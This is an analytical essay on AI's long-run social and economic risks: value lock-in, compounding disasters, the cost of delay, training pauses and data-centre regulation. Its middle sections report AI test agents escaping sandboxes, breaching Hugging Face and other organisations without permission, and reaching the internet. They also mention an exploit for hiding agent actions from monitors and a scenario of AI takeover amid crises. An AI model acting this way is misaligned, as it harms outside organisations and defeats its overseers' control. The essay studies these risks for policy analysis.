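Experiments on people provide better evidence that AI can change beliefs. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that short conversations with a persuasive chatbot shifted people's moral values and that the shift persisted at a follow-up. There were reasons to doubt this would happen, since, as *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) notes, moral judgment is partly emotional and people usually want moral advice from someone who understands human experience.

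These experiments cover only half of the loop, and AI's influence on beliefs can also correct mistakes. In a study by Costello and colleagues, short conversations with AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Whether AI entrenches errors or corrects them depends a lot on where its answers come from.

AI companies could test the whole loop by retraining one model on its own users' conversations and another on independent sources, then randomly assigning users to one or the other. Outside researchers could run a smaller test with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some volunteers. Qiu and colleagues suggest smaller tests like this.

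### Values that lag behind

A personal assistant could slow moral change without teaching anyone anything false. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) studies assistants that learn their users' values from past conversations. Because the assistant's picture of the user is always a little out of date, its advice pulls the user back towards what they used to think.

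In their model, the values that work best for a society keep changing, for example because its population is ageing. People adapt as they learn from experience, but they always lag somewhat. If conditions change at a steady speed, the lag, measured in time steps, is:

(1/w) × (1 + α/λ)

Here w is how fast people learn from experience, α is how strongly the assistant influences them, and λ is how fast the assistant updates its picture of them. With w at 0.05 and no influence from the assistant, people are 20 steps behind. With α and λ both at 0.1, the paper's defaults, they are 40 steps behind. If α rises to 0.4, they are 100 steps behind, but raising λ to 0.4 as well brings the lag back to 40.

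Users may not notice that they are behind the times. In the model, they lose trust in an assistant when it misjudges their values, and the size of that error doesn't depend on α. Someone 100 steps behind therefore finds the assistant just as agreeable as someone 40 steps behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. Flattery makes it worse by hiding even the error users could have noticed.

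Institutions can multiply the delay. Suppose laws and customs move towards public opinion as fast as people learn from experience. Compared with a society driven only by outside conditions, society then changes half as fast without AI influence, a third as fast with the default assistant, and a sixth as fast with α at 0.4 and λ at 0.1.

The paper also warns of "normative mode collapse", in which a population settles on a consensus that suits few of its members. For example, a dry region might do best with strict rules about sharing water, which the model represents as +1, and a wet region with loose ones, represented as −1. If people in both regions care far more about fitting in with each other than about their own experience, everyone ends up near 0. The dry region then runs short of water, while people in the wet region put up with pointless restrictions.

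In the basic model, the pressure to conform comes from other people, and AI does not affect the final result. AI causes conformity only in an extension where developers give every assistant the same values, which pull all users towards a single point. This is a reason to worry about uniform AI values, but not evidence that personal assistants will make everyone think alike.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that assistants should exert less influence when their users are falling behind, and should update their picture of the user faster. To do this, an assistant would need to be able to tell which values suit current conditions. They assume in their model that society is moving in the right direction, and acknowledge that this assumption fails when, for example, a country is abandoning human rights. In such a case, an assistant that held people to their earlier values might do some good.

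Feedback between AI and values does not always entrench either one. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models AI that prevents its user from cheating, which makes other people more willing to cooperate with that user. But the same commitment gives selfish people a material advantage, so their share of the population grows until hardly anyone uses the AI. This decline does not occur in the model if people can refuse to deal with those they distrust.

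### Why permanence threatens moral progress

Later generations have often rejected practices that earlier ones considered settled. In 1700 most societies permitted some form of slavery, and many educated people thought it natural. If a world government had formed then and handed its laws to incorruptible enforcers, those laws would probably have protected slave owners, and no abolitionist movement could have changed them. People today have probably made serious moral mistakes too, though they can't be sure which of their practices their descendants will condemn.

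People sometimes change their minds after hearing from those they have harmed, and are glad they did. That is enough for this argument, which doesn't depend on a belief in objective moral truth.

Values can also spread for reasons unrelated to their merits. MacAskill argues, in a passage the economist Robin Hanson quotes in Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, that dominant cultures tend to entrench themselves, so the world gradually fills with cultures that are good at lasting. The values that prevail when AI makes it possible to entrench them permanently may therefore have become dominant through conquest or skilful propaganda.

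A society that can change may recover from a bad turn, whereas a locked-in society has to live with every mistake it had at the start. A sceptic could object that moral change is often for the worse, since the last century saw the spread of fascism as well as the rise of universal human rights. But other countries were able to defeat the fascist powers because those powers had not locked themselves in. The objection is strongest when a bad turn becomes permanent, because then freezing good values early might have been the better choice.

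Moral change also depends partly on older people dying and younger ones taking over. If medicine greatly extended life, as Amodei and others hope, officials might stay in office for centuries, still holding the views they formed when young. This risk is a good reason to adopt term limits, though not to withhold the medicine.

### What could break a lock

Rivalry between societies is the oldest protection against errors becoming permanent. A country that keeps a harmful practice may lose trade and people to its neighbours, as France lost the Huguenots when it persecuted them. Hanson argues that even a power that ruled the Earth would face competition from alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. That may answer claims that such a power could preserve its errors forever, but it would do little for people living before then.

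Members of a ruling group may also disagree about what to make permanent. A general and a party leader who share power would each have reason to block a system that would always obey the other. They might prefer to keep human soldiers, whose loyalties can shift. This protection fails if one person takes control before the others realise, perhaps through instructions hidden in military AI.

A regime that relies on robot guards could survive every human opponent and still fall because of a technical failure. Identical robots share the same flaws, so an attacker who finds a way to disable one may be able to disable them all. A solar storm could also disable them by knocking out their power supply. But the fall of the regime might not restore anyone's freedom, because whoever captures the robot army might lock in their own values instead.

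Some beliefs hardened by feedback are easier to correct than others. A farmer whose crops die has a reason to doubt the AI system that told her when to plant. Mistaken beliefs about distant history or another country's intentions can last much longer, because few people encounter evidence that would correct them. If people also stop learning things for themselves, fewer will be able to recognise such evidence.

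Some attempts to prevent lock-in could cause it. Hanson objects that MacAskill wants civilisation to create enough central power to stop change for a while and limit competition between values. An authority strong enough to do that could decide never to give up that power. MacAskill and Moorhouse also propose spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and keeping advanced AI available to many groups. This avoids the problem of central power, but it also gives more people access to dangerous capabilities.

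### Permanence worth having

Some commitments are valuable because they are hard to undo. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish its protection of human dignity, a rule adopted after the Nazi dictatorship. People in a minority can't plan their lives with much confidence if their rights depend on each year's majority. Two countries might both be much safer if they could bind themselves never to build a certain biological weapon.

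A rule that protects elections, free speech or the right to leave makes it easier to find and correct other mistakes. Making such a rule permanent is much less risky than doing the same for an official religion or an economic plan, because people can still use the freedoms it protects to argue for changing everything else. Even these rules need some room for revision. People who wrote a permanent right to vote in 1800 might well have limited it to men who owned property, and a permanent definition of free speech written today might turn out to protect AI propaganda.

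One compromise is to make a rule very hard to change but not impossible, for instance by requiring large majorities in two votes held ten years apart. For treaties that AI systems enforce, countries could set an expiry date and renew the treaty if it still served them. But if the treaty bans weapons, each side would also know from the expiry date when it needs to be ready to fight.

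## Accidents, misuse and crises that compound

Suppose an economy grows 3 percent a year, but each year also brings a 2 percent chance of a disaster that destroys half of output. The disaster could be a war, an engineered epidemic or the collapse of a power grid that AI systems run. If r is growth in a normal year, p is the yearly chance of disaster and d is the share of output it destroys, then:

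average logarithmic growth = ln(1 + r) + p × ln(1 − d)

Growth multiplies from year to year, so we should average its logarithms. The first term is about 3.0 percent and the second subtracts 1.4 percentage points, leaving average growth of 1.6 percent. If the yearly chance of disaster rises to about 4.3 percent, average growth falls to zero.

Without disasters, this economy would grow 19-fold in a century. A 2 percent chance of disaster each year means two disasters per century on average, and with two the economy would grow less than fivefold. There is also about a 1 in 20 chance of five or more, which would leave people poorer than when they started.

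Suppose that without AI this economy would have grown 2 percent a year and faced no such disasters. AI adds a percentage point in normal years, but a 1.4 percent yearly chance of losing half of output would cancel that gain. The chance in the example is 2 percent, so the economy is worse off with AI, even though it grows faster in 49 years out of 50.

| Share of output destroyed | Yearly chance that cancels all growth | Yearly chance that cancels AI's extra point |
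|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 9% |
| 25% | 10% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 4.3% | 1.4% |
| 90% | 1.3% | 0.4% |

These figures assume that the economy never makes up the lost output. After the Great Depression, American income returned to its old trend within about a decade, as Jones points out in an interview with Stanford's business school (McDowell, 2026). If the economy recovered like that from every disaster, long-run growth would stay at 3 percent. If a disaster halved output and the gap closed steadily over ten years, the economy would lose about two and a half years' worth of output. So a country's ability to recover matters as much as how often disasters strike. A country can rebuild factories fairly quickly if the people who know how to run them are still alive.

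### Why the dangers may come first

Weak links delay the benefits of AI, but Jones argues that they may make its dangers arrive sooner, because an attacker can do great damage by disrupting just one essential task.

In an economy with 20 equally important tasks and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, making one task ten times as productive raises output by 5 percent. Cutting the same task to a tenth of its former level lowers output by 31 percent.

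This is worse because AI may be able to do serious damage well before it makes economies grow much faster. Jones expects AI to match the best software engineers at anything they do on a computer within five years, if it doesn't already. That may be enough to attack a power grid or the financial system. Much faster growth also requires good robots, and he thinks that growth could take 25 years to arrive.

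*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) estimates what it might cost if AI systems destabilised energy networks. In its fictional scenario, 5 to 15 percent of electricity demand in the European Union and the United States goes unmet for three months. The average of the low and high estimates is $2.26 trillion, or roughly 5 percent of what the two economies produce in a year. This reflects how much people depend on electricity, but it does not measure how likely such a blackout is.

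Engineers usually restore power within hours or days, so an attack on the grid does lasting harm mainly when something prevents the repair. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how repairs could stall when a financial crisis restricts production, failed deliveries create shortages, and communication problems slow the response. If many organisations rely on similar AI models, one error could affect them all at once. The paper adds that automation doesn't have to make an economy less stable if firms keep spare capacity, varied systems and reliable backups.

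### AI agents that left their tests

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a widely used AI platform. OpenAI was measuring how well the agents could hack, and had switched off some safeguards to see their full abilities. The agents got out of an isolated test environment and coordinated with one another without human direction. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's working machines between 11 and 13 July and downloaded four private code repositories.

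OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and announced the incident on 21 July. It said the breach had not affected its own customers' data, and promised to isolate tests more strictly, tighten access controls and improve monitoring.

Earlier signs of trouble included the first unexpected communication between agents, which OpenAI's technical report dates to May, and an outage that agents caused in an internal system in early July.

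The breach prompted Anthropic to check its own tests, and it found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations without permission. Small Wars Journal (2026) adds that Meta, a firm called Frontier Security and the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI, also reported possible rogue behaviour. The institute's report suggests that this can happen to a government even when its staff are looking for dangerous behaviour. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all worked with the same Israeli startup, which may have accidentally left a test environment connected to the internet. If so, one supplier's mistake exposed three leading developers, the kind of shared weakness that *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes.

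These incidents are strong evidence that AI agents can break into real organisations without being asked, and that a leading developer can take almost a week to notice. They are much weaker evidence about catastrophe. OpenAI says the agents were trying to solve the test they had been given, which is worrying but quite different from trying to seize power. It also says the safeguards on its public products would have caught them, though outsiders have reason to want that checked. The known damage was small. And because the tests were designed to bring out hacking, we can't use the number of incidents to estimate the yearly chance of a disaster in the growth formula.

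### Crises that make each other worse

Suppose an epidemic and a cyberattack on hospitals would each destroy 10 percent of output. If neither affected the other, together they would destroy 19 percent. But if the epidemic left nobody free to repair the hospitals' computers, the attack might destroy 30 percent of what remained, and the total loss would be 37 percent.

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes how interactions like this could lead to catastrophe. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, claims that AI will cause several harms, such as disinformation, easier access to weapons and greater inequality, and that these harms will make one another much worse. Bales also claims that the combined harm could then destroy humanity's long-term prospects, even if people could have survived each harm separately.

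He assumes a fairly ordinary future, in which no single country or company dominates the world and people can still keep up with events. The argument depends most on the second claim, which he supports mainly by arguing that some harms weaken a society's ability to deal with others.

| Proposed interaction | Evidence for it | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality leads to unrest, which weakens the state | Historical accounts by Peter Turchin and by Acemoglu and Johnson | AI has not so far caused widespread job losses |
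| Repeated emergencies use up staff, money and patience | Covid left British hospitals with little spare capacity at its peaks | Covid was far larger than any AI incident so far |
| Rich people can avoid the harm, so they don't act | Jared Diamond's account of past collapses | Where elections work, other voters can force action |
| Disinformation prevents people from agreeing on what is wrong | Language models write about as persuasively as people do | Bales thinks such campaigns have plausibly had little effect on elections so far |
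| Cyberattacks spread knowledge of how to make weapons | Bales raises the possibility without giving a case | It remains speculation |

The second interaction has the best support, because a health system ran out of capacity during Covid. But emergencies have to be large or very frequent to have that effect. The WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million, less than a thousandth of its annual spending. One such attack every week would cost about £4.8 billion a year. The health service could probably find the money, but its staff might not be able to cope with the disruption.

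Bales acknowledges that the step from interacting harms to catastrophe is speculative. One route to catastrophe he describes is a takeover by AI systems. If companies and governments have already handed AI a lot of power, AI needs less skill to take the rest, and a society in crisis is less likely to notice the takeover or agree on a response.

He does not claim that any of this is likely, and he deliberately leaves out AI's benefits, including better defences. He also mentions that harms can offset each other, since a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation. OpenAI's promise of stricter testing after the July breach is a small example. His argument is a good reason to study risks together, but it can't be used to estimate how large the combined risk is.

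Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, takes a similar view in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Windows on Theory, July 2026). He guesses that if advanced AI turns out badly, the cause will be a "hot mess" of several problems at once, much as structural tensions and a single trigger led to the First World War.

In his example, much of the harm comes from how people react. Job losses turn the public against AI, which slows the construction of data centres. Then terrorists use AI in an attack, and the American government restricts new models to laboratory and national security use. Rumours about these secret systems lead China to start its own secret programme. One side then believes it has a temporary lead and strikes first.

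A story with this many steps can seem more likely than it is. If each of six steps had an even chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would have less than a 2 percent chance. But many other sequences could end just as badly, and Barak offers this one only as an illustration. He thinks things are more likely than not to go well.

### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

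Barak thinks AI will end up helping defenders more than attackers in computer security. Software companies now have to choose between adding features, which customers pay for, and fixing flaws, which cost the company nothing until someone exploits them. If AI makes programming almost free, they can do both. A small hospital that can't afford security staff could have AI agents install updates and watch its network day and night. Eventually, AI might help programmers prove mathematically that widely used software does what it should.

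interest.co.nz gives the standard reply: a hacker needs only one flaw, and even a very capable AI system probably can't find every flaw in every program. That is true, but every flaw a defender fixes is one fewer for attackers to find. Defenders may therefore win if they search first and install the repairs quickly. Barak accepts that attackers may adopt AI sooner, so the next few years could be more dangerous than the period after them.

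ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse Now* notes that experts have warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" since the early 2000s and that it has not happened. That record is a reason to be cautious about current warnings. But for most of that period AI agents could not carry out attacks by themselves, so it is only a rough guide to the coming years.

Two of Barak's other arguments are less reassuring. He suggests that good actors could stay ahead by having more computing power than bad ones. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face came from OpenAI, which was trying to make its models safer, so it also matters whether good actors can control their own systems. He also suggests that protecting many systems might partly be a matter of protecting one AI layer they share. That would make updates easier, but a flaw in that layer could expose every system that relies on it.

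Barak is less sure about biological weapons. An attacker needs materials and equipment as well as information, and must use them without being detected. Governments could make an attack harder by screening orders for synthetic DNA, and could limit the damage by detecting outbreaks early and developing vaccines faster. He expects freely available AI models to keep improving, so he sees refusals to answer dangerous questions mainly as a way to gain time for these defences.

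Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that warnings of AI-enabled biological attacks rest on limited evidence, because no such attack has happened, and that experts still disagree about how worried to be. The lack of attacks so far is only mildly comforting, because the systems that might make one easier are so new. Nobody yet has a well-tested estimate of the yearly chance of such a disaster.

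### When protection absorbs the gains

Even a successful defence costs money. GDP includes a security guard's wages just as it includes a nurse's, so an economy that spends more and more on protection can appear to grow while living standards barely rise.

Jones calculates that if people value a statistical life at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each of them, more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over two decades, that would justify spending about 5 percent of GDP a year to remove the risk. He also points out that countries gave up about 4 percent of GDP to reduce a risk of death from Covid of about 0.3 percent. These figures show what people might be willing to pay if the spending worked. Jones's simple calculation leaves out how effective the spending would be, so it does not show that any available programme would remove the risk. He suggests more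 modestly that the United States could easily justify spending $100 billion on AI safety, about a third of one percent of its GDP.

Suppose again that AI raises growth from 2 to 3 percent a year. Permanently spending another third of a percent of GDP on protection would use up about four months of that extra growth, and spending another 5 percent of GDP would use up a little over five years of it. After that, people would be better off than with 2 percent growth, as long as the share of GDP spent on protection stopped rising.

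Spending on protection might keep rising. If attackers and defenders keep buying better AI to outdo each other, both can spend more every year while the number of successful attacks stays the same. To absorb all the extra growth, the share of GDP spent on protection would have to rise by roughly one percentage point a year, which no country could sustain for long. A smaller yearly increase could still absorb much of it.

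Some protective measures have other benefits. Early detection of viruses and faster vaccines would also save lives in a natural epidemic, and better-written software fails less often even when nobody attacks it. Spending on guards and on monitoring staff has fewer such benefits, so two countries with the same protection budget could end up with very different living standards.

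## How delay and badly designed rules could cost benefits

Protective measures can also cause deaths by delaying a technology that would have saved lives. If a regulator takes an extra year to approve a drug that would have saved a thousand people, those people die of their disease, and hardly anyone connects their deaths with the regulator. A new drug that kills a hundred patients gets more attention, because reporters can name the victims and their families can sue. Officials who want to avoid blame therefore have a reason to be too cautious.

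Occasionally someone can identify a victim of delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The essay calls for slower AI development, so he evidently thinks some delays are worth the harm they cause.

The people a good rule saves are just as hard to name, because the accident that would have killed them never happens. Companies also have a reason to exaggerate how many lives their products will save. Estimates of the benefits lost to caution therefore need as much scrutiny as estimates of the harm it has prevented.

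### Nuclear power and Golden Rice

After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany shut roughly half of its nuclear capacity. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity, and that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. Their 2019 working paper put the total cost at about $12 billion a year, but the 2022 published version lowered it to €3–8 billion. A supporter of the shutdown could object that pollution does steady harm while a nuclear accident could ruin a whole region at once. Jarvis and his co-authors reply that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of accidents for the shutdown to look worthwhile.

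Peter Lang, a researcher in Australia, produced a much larger estimate in 2017. He calculated that nuclear power could have prevented up to 9.5 million deaths worldwide if it had kept growing and getting cheaper as it did before the late 1960s. But construction costs also rose in France, where the government strongly supported nuclear power, so hostile rules can't fully explain why progress stopped. The German estimate is more reliable because it concerns reactors that existed and worked.

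The dispute over Golden Rice is also about whether the technology was ready. Scientists genetically modified this rice to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A blinds and kills many children in poor countries. The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that India had lost about 1.4 million years of life to a decade of delay, assuming farmers could have planted the rice from the early 2000s. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover, who study farming in developing countries, blame the delay mainly on breeding problems. If the early varieties yielded too little, few farmers would have grown them even without opposition.

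With AI, the alternative is harder still to estimate, since most of the treatments it might deliver do not exist yet.

### What a year's delay would cost

A simple calculation compares the lives that a delay costs with the lives it might save, counting only people who are alive now. Suppose AI would prevent D deaths a year, N people are alive, and a delay of t years lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by x. The delay costs D × t lives and saves x × N lives on average, so it is worthwhile if:

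x > D × t / N

About 8.2 billion people are alive. If AI would prevent one million deaths a year, a year's delay is justified when it lowers the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.012 percentage points, or 1 in 8,200. If AI would prevent all of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year, the delay would have to lower that chance by more than about 0.7 percentage points to be justified.

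| Length of delay | Reduction needed if AI would prevent 1 million deaths a year | Reduction needed if AI would prevent 60 million |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 0.0004 points | 0.02 points |
| 1 year | 0.012 points | 0.7 points |
| 2 years | 0.024 points | 1.5 points |
| 20 years | 0.24 points | 15 points |

Delaying the benefits of AI does about as much harm even if those benefits are still far away. If AI will start to prevent a million deaths a year in 2040, and a delay today moves that date to 2041, a million more people will die. But a pause in training might not delay treatments by the same amount. If a clinical trial is the step holding up a new drug, the drug may reach patients on the same day even if an AI company stops training for two weeks. Doctors can also keep using existing AI systems during the pause.

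The calculation makes delay look worse than it is. It leaves out everyone who would be born later if humanity survived, as well as permanent dictatorship and other disasters that people would survive. It also counts each death equally, although people who die in an ordinary year are mostly old. If the people AI saved would live ten more years on average, while the average person alive has forty years left, the figure of 0.012 points falls to 0.003. This adjustment would not apply if AI also ended ageing, because an old person might then gain as many years as a young one.

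Other omissions make delay look better than it is. The calculation leaves out illness, poverty and boring work that AI might reduce without preventing any deaths. It assumes that the delay lowers the risk, but if developers learn nothing in the meantime, the same disaster may happen a year later. And if only careful developers slow down, a careless one may reach dangerous capabilities first. Formal models, such as Nick Bostrom's model of when to launch advanced AI, can include some of these factors.

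### Why standing still can be dangerous

The calculation also treats the world without new AI as safe, although people already have nuclear weapons and can engineer viruses. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025 version) argues that once any dangerous technology exists, further development can lower the total risk of catastrophe as well as raise consumption.

Faster development could lower the total risk of catastrophe, partly because it shortens the time that a society spends at each level of technology. Suppose today's technology brings a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe every year until people develop good defences. The total risk is 9.5 percent if that takes 100 years and 4.9 percent if it takes 50. A society that stops developing and never gets the defences has a 63 percent chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years.

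Faster development may also make each year more dangerous. If doubling the speed also doubled the yearly risk, the total risk in the example would return to 9.5 percent, cancelling the benefit of speed. If the yearly risk more than doubled, speeding up would raise the total risk. So some rate of growth may minimize the total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that this rate is typically above zero and could easily be high. A society growing more slowly than that could become both richer and safer by growing faster.

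Their second reason is that richer people will pay more for safety. Someone who has plenty gains little from another purchase but has a good life to lose. Risk might therefore rise as dangerous technologies appear and then fall as people get rich enough to spend heavily on protection. In an earlier version, Aschenbrenner called this period a "time of perils", during which even brief stagnation could do lasting damage. But he also found that if risk grows quickly with the size of the economy and research yields less and less, catastrophe may be impossible to avoid at any rate of growth.

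Critics doubt that wealth would make governments so careful. A commenter in the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* points out that even a rich country may build dangerous weapons because it fears conquest. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument about wealth relies on good policy, and rivals who don't trust each other may be unable to adopt it. Another commenter asks why many of the graphs cover hundreds of years, when people who worry about AI usually think about the next 20 to 100. If the danger arrives in 2035, the wealth that could have prevented it in 2150 won't help much.

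The argument is also weaker for AI than for technology in general. In their 2024 working paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider what happens if all technologies speed up together, but faster progress in AI alone might bring new dangers sooner without doing the same for the defences. Slowing AI for a year while research on vaccines and computer security continued would not be stagnation in their sense. Their argument is stronger against a permanent ban on advanced AI, because people would then have to face pandemics and other existing dangers indefinitely without AI's help.

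### What the training pauses bought

In August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company needed to meet the right standards of alignment, security and monitoring for more capable models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*. That year, OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold while it used smaller runs to study how the models behaved and to test its safeguards.

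The August pause gave OpenAI time to isolate its test environments better and to extend its monitoring, which should now raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that this monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing needed for the work it covers, and that the stricter security caused significant costs and delays to research. Despite these measures, another model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet in September.

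OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they succeeded. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI says it fixed these flaws.

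One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) explains that an attacker could have exploited it to run code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers have now released a corrected version, so the second pause probably made people outside OpenAI safer too. The pause lasted only 11 days. Even if it delayed every benefit of AI by that long, and AI would prevent a million deaths a year, lowering the chance of everyone dying by about 1 in 270,000 would be enough to make up for the lives lost to the delay.

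Outsiders can't fully check what either pause achieved. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research had separately found an exploit that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Commenters quoted by the Chinese news outlet Yicai noted that people outside OpenAI can't easily tell a pause for safety from a training run that is going badly. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says the company's new requirements slow down releases and gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it has held back.

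In a post at the end of August, Anthropic said it too had interrupted some of its work, halting external tests of its models' hacking abilities and pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks.

### An extra year or two

Amodei wants much more time than these pauses provided. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he believes "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to work on alignment. He proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, companies in democracies agree on standards and limits, and governments then seek a global agreement.

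Whether a two-year delay is justified depends heavily on how dangerous AI is. Suppose someone puts the chance of AI killing everyone at 10 percent and expects the delay to cut that chance by a fifth, or 2 percentage points. That reduction would justify the delay even if AI would otherwise prevent all deaths during those two years. For someone who starts at 0.1 percent, the same cut is only 0.02 points, which is slightly too little to justify the delay even if AI would prevent only a million deaths a year.

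How much a delay improves safety also depends on when it happens. In 2023, Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and others called for a six-month pause, but Amodei did not sign their letter. He says the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or carry out serious cyberattacks. Researchers can learn much more about controlling such behaviour now that they have models that show it, so a month of delay today would probably improve safety more than a month in 2023 would have.

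Amodei has not got the slowdown of a year or two that he proposed. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. In a second essay at the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. He described this as an experiment and a small first step.

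Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this promise hopelessly inadequate. Even if the most dangerous capabilities are six model generations away, which he considers optimistic, the waits would add up to 12 weeks. The promise would at least do little to delay benefits to patients, since it restricts only one use of a new model and a hospital could start using the model straight away.

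Amodei's second essay also calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States' lead over China is shorter than that, so he thinks the two countries would probably have to slow down together.

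### The pause in Texas

Texas restricted data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, for reasons that had little to do with dangerous AI. In August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott paused new connections to the state's main power grid until its operator, ERCOT, had audited the projects. He wanted to know how they would affect the grid, water supplies and household electricity bills. ERCOT faced requests for an estimated 474 gigawatts (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). That is roughly five times the most electricity the grid has ever supplied at once, so developers would never have built most of these projects anyway.

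The first order had large gaps. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott orders TCEQ to pause environmental permits for data centers* (2026) reports that ERCOT could stop only projects that would draw at least 75 megawatts from its grid. Smaller data centres and those with their own power plants could go ahead. A rule like this may encourage developers to build gas generators next to their data centres, which could make the air dirtier for neighbours. In September, Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits, with no fixed end date.

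The state resumed issuing those permits in November, before the audit's findings were public. SpaceX soon received one for a $24 billion project, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. ERCOT expected to complete the audit by 10 December and present it a week later.

So far, Texas has gained information but no better rules. The state had struggled to find out how much water data centres use, but 95 percent of the projects have now answered its questions, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). But by early December, only six of more than 400 had indicated that they might make their individual answers public. Abbott has since lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who has promised a new moratorium when she takes office in January. If regulators have to repeat the work, developers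 will have waited twice for much the same information.

### Controls that concentrate power

Narayanan and Kapoor warn against much stronger controls on AI in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, which would give people time to adapt. If only a few approved companies could build powerful AI, those companies would gain a lot of power, and a flaw in one of their systems could affect everyone who relied on it. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens summarizes them as arguing that drastic measures against superintelligent AI will make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather reduce uncertainty and make society better able to absorb harm and recover.

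A review in the legal journal Jotwell points out that their warning does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes or environmental damage. Their argument therefore largely does not apply to the Texas audit, whatever its other faults.

The main reply is that people can't recover from some harms. A court can compensate workers whom a faulty hiring system rejected, but it can't bring back people killed by an engineered plague. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that defences can keep up, because some technologies, such as biological weapons, seem much easier to attack with than to defend against. They want governments to build the means to halt frontier AI development worldwide, and eventually to halt it until researchers can show that it is safe to continue, which they say could take decades.

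Even supporters of a halt accept part of Narayanan and Kapoor's concern. Barnett and Scher list slow AI benefits among the drawbacks of their plan. They rate its risks of war, misuse and loss of control as low, but its risk of harmful lock-in as medium, the same as for light regulation. For example, an agency that can find and shut down any large data centre could shut down one that belongs to the government's opponents.

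Governments could reduce this danger by dividing the power to order a shutdown among several countries. An expiry date would also help, though companies could prepare for it, as countries can when a weapons treaty is due to end. Governments could limit the harm to patients by leaving existing medical and scientific systems running while restricting the training of more capable ones.

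## How formal models weigh growth and longer life against catastrophe

The rule for judging a delay counted deaths, but not how much better life might become for the survivors. Some economists and philosophers have built models that include both, to compare a richer or longer life with a chance that everyone dies. Depending on the assumptions, the acceptable risk of extinction in these models ranges from almost zero to 97 percent. Much of the disagreement is about the value of money, the length of life and whose lives count, so two people could agree about AI and still get very different answers.

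### Break-even risk

Suppose an AI system will either improve everyone's life or kill everyone. Let p be the chance of catastrophe, and count death as zero. Using the system is worthwhile if:

(1 − p) × value of the better future ≥ value of the present one

The break-even risk is the value of p at which the two sides are equal:

break-even risk = 1 − (value of the present future / value of the better one)

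This formula depends on how much a year of life is worth relative to a year's consumption. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) uses a typical American value of $250,000 for a year of life and average consumption of about $40,000 a year, which makes a year of life worth about six times a year's consumption.

We also need to know how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. Economists measure this with a number called relative risk aversion, or γ. If γ is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich. If γ is 2, it is worth a quarter as much. With today's consumption set to 1, the value of a year of life at consumption c is:

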